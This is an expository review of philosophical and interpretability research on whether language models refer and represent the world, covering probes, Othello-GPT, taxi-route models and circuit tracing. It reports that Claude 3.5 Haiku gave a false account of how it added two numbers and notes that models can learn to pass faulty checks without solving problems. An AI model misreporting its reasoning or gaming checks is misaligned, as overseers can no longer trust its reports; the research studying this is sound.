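They describe a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His use of the name refers to Peano because it goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

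A model trained on Luke's sentence receives a name with the same history. Neither Luke nor the model can inspect that history. Similarly, many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts. If this is right, a word can have a meaning that its user has never learned, and Bender and Koller's argument about learning does not show that a model's words are meaningless.

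Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models refer. Whether a model refers depends on whether it belongs to the language community, and the strongest objection is that it lacks the necessary intentions. In Saul Kripke's theory, which Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A child can do this without thinking about reference, but it is unclear whether a model can do it at all.

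Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with the outside. Most people would agree that Izzy's words refer. But we may grant this because he is human and we assume he has thoughts and wants to communicate them.

Others weaken the requirement. Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build it to continue past usage, and that Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that a model's text derives its meaning from the human text it was trained on, even if the model is a simple program that predicts words from counts. New names are difficult for this view. If a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names one part of it, the name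 has no earlier use to derive its meaning from. They suggest that we may credit the model with an intention if doing so best explains its behaviour.

These replies concern linguistic meaning, the meaning words have as part of a language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, contrasts it with speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate. Inherited reference can make a hallucinated birthday a false statement about a real person, but it gives no reason to trust the model. If even a program that counts words can refer to Peano, referring to him is not evidence that a model knows anything about him.

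### Training that rewards correct answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a stronger claim, that some of a model's internal states are about things in the world whether or not anyone interprets them. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and a thing in the world, solves the problem. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture, to other words or to a database entry only connects one representation to another. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

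On this theory, an internal state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Functions come from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges for a similar reason. This explains how a representation can be wrong. When those cells respond to an illusory edge, they are failing to do what evolution selected them to do.

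A model trained on text gets information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, which is also how most people know about enriched uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from post-training that a model's internal states also have the right function. In their example, judges rank answers only by how truthful they are. Internal states that help to produce true answers survive this training because they track the facts, so tracking the facts becomes their function. A hallucination is then a malfunction, like seeing an illusory edge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can have this effect in narrow domains such as board games.

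The philosopher Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a model's words have meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is doesn't matter, because even simple organisms can have meaningful internal states.

I think a more serious problem is that judges reward what they believe to be true. If they share a misconception, they will reward the answer that repeats it, and training may select states that track the judges' opinions. Millière and Buckner illustrate a similar puzzle in biology with a frog whose fly detector sometimes responds to bees. We can say that the detector represents flies if catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. But a model's training rewards agreement with the judges, so truth matters only as far as they can recognise it.

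The theory also has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. If an untrained model's random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, the untrained model's states would mean nothing, because they have no training history. The two models would still give the same answers, so meaning in this sense does not make a model more accurate.

### What images, tools and checked tasks change

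The octopus could learn only from messages on the cable, but many current models also learn from images, use tools, and receive rewards for completing tasks that a program can check.

An octopus with captioned photographs could learn to pick out a coconut, which would fill the most concrete gap in its knowledge. Some evidence suggests that models connect pictures with words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English descriptions, in other languages and in images. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

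Searle considered a version of his argument with a camera attached, and replied that the man in the room would only receive more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think images are not enough, but for a different reason. They discuss CLIP, a 2021 model that learns to match pictures with captions, and doubt that its states represent the world, because its training rewards only correct matching. This seems too strict to me. A caption usually matches a photograph because it describes the scene correctly, and I find it hard to see why learning to match them should count for less than learning to predict moves in a board game.

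Coelho Mollo and Millière are more convincing on robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody retrains the language model based on whether the robot succeeds, so having a body doesn't change what the model's states represent. RT-2, by contrast, learns to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal, and its training preserves states that help the robot act successfully. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, they name Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as newer systems like RT-2.

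Tools connect a model to the present state of the world. Salvaggio objects that live data still reach a chatbot as text. This objection has little force on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, in which meaning depends on what caused the text and how training shaped the model's use of it. They leave open whether the meaning belongs to the model or to a larger system that includes its memory and tools.

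A model that can run code also has something close to the oracle that Merrill and colleagues imagined. It can test whether two expressions have the same value without needing a programmer to write the test. But no finite number of runs would show it that the hidden number M is infinite.

Automatically checked tasks reduce the influence of judges' opinions. If a program checks the solution to an equation, a popular but wrong answer gets no reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss such rewards, but their argument fits these cases better than it fits human ratings, because success depends on whether the answer is correct. However, a model can learn to pass a faulty check without solving the problem. The method can tie a model's states to numbers and programs, but a program can rarely check a paragraph about coconuts except by comparing it with more text.

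### Which theory each verdict depends on

In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language software, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). People who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree here, because they have different theories of what gives a word meaning:

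| Source of meaning | Verdict on a model trained on text alone | What images, tools and checked tasks add |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker's intentions or conscious mind | Its words have only the meaning that readers supply | Nothing, unless the system comes to have intentions or a mind |
| Relations to other concepts | Its words have part of their meaning, more for "justice" than for "coconut" | Knowledge of how things look and behave |
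| A history of use leading back to the thing | Its words refer, if it belongs to the language community or does not need to | Nothing essential |
| Selection for tracking the thing | Its internal states have meaning in narrow domains at most, until training rewards accuracy | A stronger case where the reward depends on real success |

The claim that correlations in text can never connect a model's words to the world is easiest to defend under the first theory. In a comment on the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated causal chain changes nothing in principle. That is a fair point about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can represent things, which they say is not enough for understanding. They also warn that the states may track features of the world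 that match no human concept.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid choosing between rival theories of representation. They take five conditions from these theories, including carrying information, influencing behaviour and arising through selection, and argue that language models meet all of them. They find the evidence that models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

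If meaning depends on relations between concepts, or on states that track the world, researchers can look for much of the answer inside the model.

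## Whether models represent the world that text describes

A model might answer correctly that Lyon is in France because it has stored a sentence saying so, or because its internal activity places Lyon on something like a map, which it could also use to answer many other questions. The answer often looks the same either way, so researchers study the internal activity itself. Finding structure there is easier than showing that it affects the model's answers.

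Beckmann and Queloz sort the possible findings into tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding of a thing if a single internal representation unites the many ways the thing appears in text. It has state-of-the-world understanding if the connections between its representations match the facts, for example by linking "Marie Curie" with "physicist". This understanding can be static, for facts that stay the same, or dynamic, if the model updates the representation as a situation changes. The highest tier is a grasp of the principles that unify many facts.

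### From decodable to used information

Write h for the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer. A linear probe multiplies these by weights w and adds a constant b:

score = w · h + b

A positive score might mean "this city is in Europe". Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. If it does well, a simple formula can extract the information from h.

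A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its hidden state, h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes several ways this can happen. Later layers may ignore the information. The probe may detect something that accompanies the property, such as how common a word is. A complex probe may also work out the property itself from other information in h. Researchers can check by training the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy is little evidence of what the model represents.

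Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the worry with climate models. A program could find jet streams in a climate model's output even if no variable in the model stands for one, but nobody would conclude from this that the model understands jet streams.

Showing use takes an intervention. One method erases the part of h that the probe reads:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then does worse on tasks that require the property, it was probably using it. Another method, patching, replaces that part of h with the corresponding part from a different input. If the model processes "Lyon" with the relevant part of "Tokyo" and starts to answer as though Lyon were in Asia, the information affects its answers. Barez and colleagues caution that erasing one property can damage others, and that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the information was unused, because the model may have a second copy.

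### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour now occupies a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The model was given only move labels such as "E3", without the board or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a set of about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which were held back for testing. The random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and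 the championship version's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then trained a new version only on games that did not begin with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. That difference suggests the low error was not due to the probes alone.

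To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A model that only matched familiar sequences would not be expected to follow the rules on such boards.

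Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding. A linear probe was 99.6% accurate at classifying each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, while the best linear probe for black and white reached 75%. Black means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't reverse its reading according to whose turn it is. Using these categories, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the model's activity at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

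This is strong evidence of dynamic state-of-the-world understanding, though only for a 64-square board with no uncertainty. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the model sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions, which suggests that it uses both methods together.

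### Places and dates in Llama-2

Othello-GPT learned only from games, whereas Llama-2 is a family of general language models from Meta with up to 70 billion weights. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of place and time in Llama-2. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the model and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

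They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for New York City, where many of the places are obscure. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark note that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn where each country lies from its training labels. To test this, they trained probes with all the places in one country left out, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving the country out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16, still well below the 0.5 expected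 by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. The model therefore seems to represent some geography beyond country labels, but the probe learns part of the map from its training labels.

The evidence that Llama-2 uses this information is weaker than for Othello-GPT. In the 7-billion-weight model, Gurnee and Tegmark set the activity of one unit that tracked dates to different values and asked when a song, a film and a book were written. The decade the model predicted changed with the value. Silencing a unit that tracked location made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "the highest mountain in". These tests show that single units affect some predictions, but not that the model uses a map to answer which of two cities is further north.

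The finding is consistent with a static understanding of the state of the world, since the representations link places to their locations and works to their dates. Gurnee and Tegmark call such representations ingredients of a world model and say they are not themselves a dynamic causal model.

### Concepts and facts in larger models

For larger models, the evidence is strongest at the level of concepts. Researchers often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity using as few active units as possible. Each unit, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can name. Beckmann and Queloz describe millions of such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. In a 2025 study by Tarng and colleagues, a feature for eyes responded to the word in several languages,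 to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye, a range that a table of word pairs could not easily account for.

Researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses, so each feature needs its own causal test. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed such a test because amplifying it changed the model's answers. This is evidence of conceptual understanding, but a model can represent every mention of a bridge in the same way without linking the bridge to any correct fact.

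Beckmann and Queloz also explain how a transformer could store facts. In some layers, a strongly active feature adds other features through learned weights. The feature for "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, can add "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937" to what later layers receive. Intervention studies support the general account that these layers retrieve facts about a subject. The stored facts are still correlations learned from regularities in text, but they connect representations of things and not only strings of words, so a fact learned from one wording can inform an answer in another.

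Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All learned the layout of the board, and their internal board features closely resembled one another, so the result doesn't depend on the design of one small network. But the researchers trained the models on Othello, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot represents when a user describes a room or a quarrel.

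### The taxi model and its map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that the usual tests were too easy. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full. A program can therefore score highly on next-move accuracy without representing the board at all.

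Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and others from random walks. The models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. Those trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations.

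Two further measures test whether a model treats the city as a consistent place.

- **Compression** uses two different routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Every legal continuation of one is then legal for the other. The score is the share of cases in which the model finds no false difference between them.
- **Distinction** uses two routes that end in different situations. Some continuations are legal after one but not after the other. Recall is the share of these that the model tells apart correctly, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

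In both tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold of 1%. The random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression and almost perfectly on distinction. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on compression and 0.20 on distinction recall.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so random errors alone didn't seem to explain the result. Detours caused a more practical problem, cutting the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69% when random legal turns replaced just 1% of its choices.

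A second team, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), examined the internals of the same models in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found that the random-walk model contains a good map after all. For each intersection, they computed the model's average activity there minus its average activity everywhere. From these differences, they could read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

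Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses its internal representation of the taxi's position by changing that representation. When the taxi was one turn away from its goal, they subtracted the pattern for its real position and added the pattern for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the goal. The model chose the turn that was right for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the added pattern belonged to a random intersection and none without the edit. The model's map of streets is less complete. When they inserted an intersection's pattern and gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets.

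The bad routes had another cause. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. On long journeys far from the goal, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. These errors are not random, which may be why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than the one with random mistakes.

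The model can also fail the compression test when its activity represents the correct position. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activity placed both routes at the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, during difficult continuations. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under frequent forced detours from 63% to 72%. These improvements were only partial, so the model may have problems beyond losing its place.

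The original criticism holds up much better for the other two models:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where moving the taxi internally worked in most trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 94.0% |

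The models trained on shortest routes represent the direction of the goal and use it. This, along with whatever regularities they learned about efficient routes, was enough for excellent results on ordinary trips. These models are a clear example of what the critics describe, a system that performs well with only a poor model of the domain. The random-walk model has a static understanding of the street network and a dynamic understanding of the taxi's position, but the dynamic understanding breaks down under unfamiliar conditions.

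### The orbit model and Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts planets' positions has learned the mechanics behind them. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer on the coordinates. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

They did not look for Newton's law in the model's activity. They reasoned that a model with the right picture of a domain should learn related tasks from few examples, and should generalise in ways that fit that picture. For domains with a limited number of states, such as Othello, they trained the model briefly on many small sets of examples. In each set, every board position had a random label, 0 or 1. They then measured two probabilities over new examples:

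respects state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both scores should be high. A model that always answers 0 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an idealised learner that had access to the planets' true relative positions, velocities and masses. The transformer showed little tendency to generalise as this learner did.

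They also trained it on a small set of true gravitational forces. Under Newton's law the force between two bodies is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's force predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that would reproduce them, it found nonsensical laws, and different ones for different samples of solar systems.

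The experiment does show that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse. Kepler described those ellipses long before Newton explained them, and the model likewise never had to compute a force to predict the next position. Newton's law would belong to Beckmann and Queloz's highest tier, so a model could fail this test and still keep track of where each planet is.

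For Othello, the 2025 study found that models tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the full position. The taxi model similarly has similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues show that this grouping can exist alongside a detailed map and even protect it, because a model that confuses two such intersections still produces a legal turn. A bias towards legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a map.

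### Whether the results carry over to current models

Othello and Manhattan's streets are closed worlds with fixed rules, and the training data covered them thoroughly. Ordinary text describes an open world incompletely and sometimes falsely. A transformer that can reconstruct an Othello board from moves is evidence that predicting tokens can produce a world model, but not that a chatbot has one for medicine or family life.

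The failures don't necessarily carry over to current chatbots either, because the taxi and orbit models never had a chatbot's broad training text or post-training. Vafa and colleagues did test general models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted different continuations after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the taxi re-analysis is a reason not to treat a low compression score as proof of an incoherent internal picture.

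The effect of training data seems more likely to carry over to language models. Training on random walks produced a far better map than training on efficient routes. In the 2024 study, the Othello model trained on random games also kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. People write for a purpose and leave out what their readers already know, so their text resembles championship games more than random ones. But it is also far more varied than either kind of game, which may partly compensate.

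Some errors that look like faulty reasoning may come from such gaps. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a puzzle in which someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 sometimes answered as though the person would believe the label. Pi and colleagues found that stating what transparency implies fixed many errors of this kind.

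Recent models have far fewer gaps, but storing a fact and keeping track of a changing situation remain different abilities. In HalluWorld, even the strongest models sometimes failed to keep track. This behavioural result can't show whether the models lack a representation of the situation or, like the taxi model, have one and lose track of where they are in it.

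## Whether answers come from sound procedures or shortcuts

A language model can have an accurate internal representation of the world and still answer a question without using it. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could reach "Austin" in two ways. It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned only that "Austin" tends to appear near "capital" and "Dallas". The second way is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer in common cases without following the structure of the problem.

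### Tracing the steps behind an answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains a method that researchers at Anthropic developed to follow such steps. Most units inside a model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to imitate those units using nameable features, like those a sparse autoencoder finds. Their largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. An average of about 235 are active on each token.

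For a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold fixed the way the model moves information between words. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and corrections:

contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. The most influential contributions, drawn as arrows, form a graph from the prompt to the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers check it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

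Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas question. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

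They then asked the same question about Oakland, recorded the features for California, and replaced the Texas features with them while the model processed the question about Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the intermediate step through the state mattered. But the graph also contained a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, which means the model was using the two-step inference and the shortcut at the same time.

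### When a familiar name leads to a guess

The same method helps explain why a model sometimes guesses when it should decline. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. In their graphs, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default in any chat. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress them, so the model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, in one case chess.

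They also found the mechanism behind a natural error. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, even though it didn't know his papers. Strongly suppressing those features eventually made the model decline to answer. This fits what Fan and colleagues suspected about obscure but real papers.

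The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

### How much the tracing explains

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

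Ameisen and colleagues tested an imitation of a small 18-layer model on words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Without correction terms, the imitation's top prediction matched the original's in about 50% of cases. In one representative graph, features accounted for 80% of the influence by a lenient measure and 61% by a stricter one. Corrections that nobody can interpret accounted for the rest. Researchers then discard about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes to make it readable, which removes roughly another fifth of the explained behaviour. Nobody has measured what share of everything a model can do is explained by these methods.

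Because the method holds fixed how information moves between words, it can't show why the model drew on one word and not another. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint project in which researchers from five organisations reproduced many of the findings, mostly on small open models. The project's report describes the graphs as "execution traces", not general algorithms.

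### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Addition is a good test of whether models use general procedures, because everyone agrees on what the right procedure does. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits and a memorised rule that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

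When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. Its estimate of the size stayed about right, but the last digit changed. The final 8 is what one would expect if the model had added 9 to 9, but the same reasoning predicts that suppressing the final 9 would give 92, and the model answered 91.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the graph showed no such procedure, so the model's explanation was a false report of what it had done. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations, and learned to add through separate adjustments that rewarded correct predictions.

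The rule for 6 and 9 applies in varied contexts. The same feature was active on tables of astronomical observations, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time. It was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from a year ending in 9. The model predicted 1995 as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

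Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found similar rules in four openly released models. They located the circuit for problems such as "226 − 68 =" and then examined its individual units. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Others responded to even numbers, or to numbers within a certain range. Each active unit adds a little to the scores of some possible answers:

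score(r) ≈ Σₙ aₙ · vₙ(r)

Here aₙ is the activity of unit n on this problem, and vₙ(r) is how much that unit boosts the answer r. Suppose one unit boosts every answer from 150 to 180 and another boosts every answer ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both, and further rules can separate these three.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to at least one such rule, although they accepted a match when the problems that activated a unit overlapped only about 60% with those the rule covers. When they switched off all the units for one rule at a time, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other problems. They call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor simply remember the answers.

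The method makes mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong, but together they favored the correct answer slightly less strongly. The researchers had first suspected that the model failed when too few rules applied. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads digits separately could more easily learn the school method, and the researchers acknowledge that the results might differ for such a model.

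### A general procedure for addition

A much simpler network did learn a general procedure. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) retells how researchers trained it on modular addition, in which totals wrap around after a fixed number, like hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. Someone left the training running over a holiday and returned to find that the network could solve problems it had never seen. It had also become simpler inside, as though a rule had replaced a long list. Researchers call this delayed change "grokking".

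Neel Nanda and others worked out the rule in 2023. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so that passing the top of the clock takes care of itself. It then has to turn an angle back into a number. In simplified form, it gives each candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each value of k is a circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. For the correct answer every cosine equals 1. A single circle barely separates that answer from its neighbours, and a faster circle separates them better but gives high scores to some numbers far away. Combining circles solves both problems, as a hypothetical clock with 100 positions shows:

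| Candidate answer | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| One too high | 0.998 | 0.905 | 1.903 |
| 43 too high | −0.905 | 0.998 | 0.093 |

This procedure works for every pair of numbers on the clock, whether or not the pair appeared in training. It is an example of "principled understanding", the highest tier of understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's earlier paper.

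A small network that only does clock arithmetic is weak evidence about how a chatbot works. But Queloz and Beckmann also cite work by Feucht and others (2026) on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found their bag of heuristics. Llama answers "What month is eight months after June?" by converting June to 6, adding 8 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The same 28 units in one layer also handle weekdays, hours and plain sums. They too use circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

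Part of the apparent contradiction between the two results comes from how researchers describe the mechanism. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but like part of a circle with period 10 alongside its neighbours. Ameisen and colleagues think their pathways for size and last digit are rough versions of the calculation with circles. According to the joint project on circuit tracing, the imitation network can also break up such circles, leaving what looks like a table of separate rules. However, Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of the mechanism, and some of the features that Ameisen and colleagues found, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit on any circle.

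Llama therefore seems to use a general procedure for addition alongside other rules. Llama3-8B still made errors with numbers below 1,000, which matters to users deciding how far to trust its answers.

### Sound and unsound mechanisms side by side

Queloz and Beckmann think this mixture is typical of language models and call it "polyphony". They compare a model to a jury that sits for several days, with new jurors each morning who know only what is in earlier jurors' notes. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but all contribute to a single verdict.

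They call a mechanism sound if its internal states correspond, and not by accident, to the parts of a problem that matter, and if its steps make use of that correspondence. A failure doesn't prove that a model lacks a sound mechanism, because several other things can go wrong:

- The question may not activate the mechanism.
- The model may apply it to the wrong situation, as the taxi model did when it lost its place on a good map.
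- Worse mechanisms may outweigh it. Some models have a circuit that correctly checks whether a syllogism is valid, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits. In another experiment, on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.
- The model may have too little room to compute before it answers, a problem that letting it write out intermediate steps can solve.

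A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative. It had learned which actors' names went with good reviews in its training data, and replacing an actor's name often reversed its classification.

A model can also explain a rule correctly, fail to apply it, and then recognize the error. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines must rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, said correctly that the two don't rhyme. A good explanation is evidence that a person can do the task, but with a model, researchers have to test each ability separately.

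Even evidence from inside a model can mislead. If researchers find a sound circuit for a task but it is inactive in some case, they can't conclude that the model is guessing, because it may have another sound circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that twenty searches of GPT-2 for a set of connections sufficient for a task found several sets with little overlap. A crude rule's contribution to an answer also doesn't show that the answer is unsound. "The sum is near 92" is a crude rule, but it is part of a method that gives the right answer.

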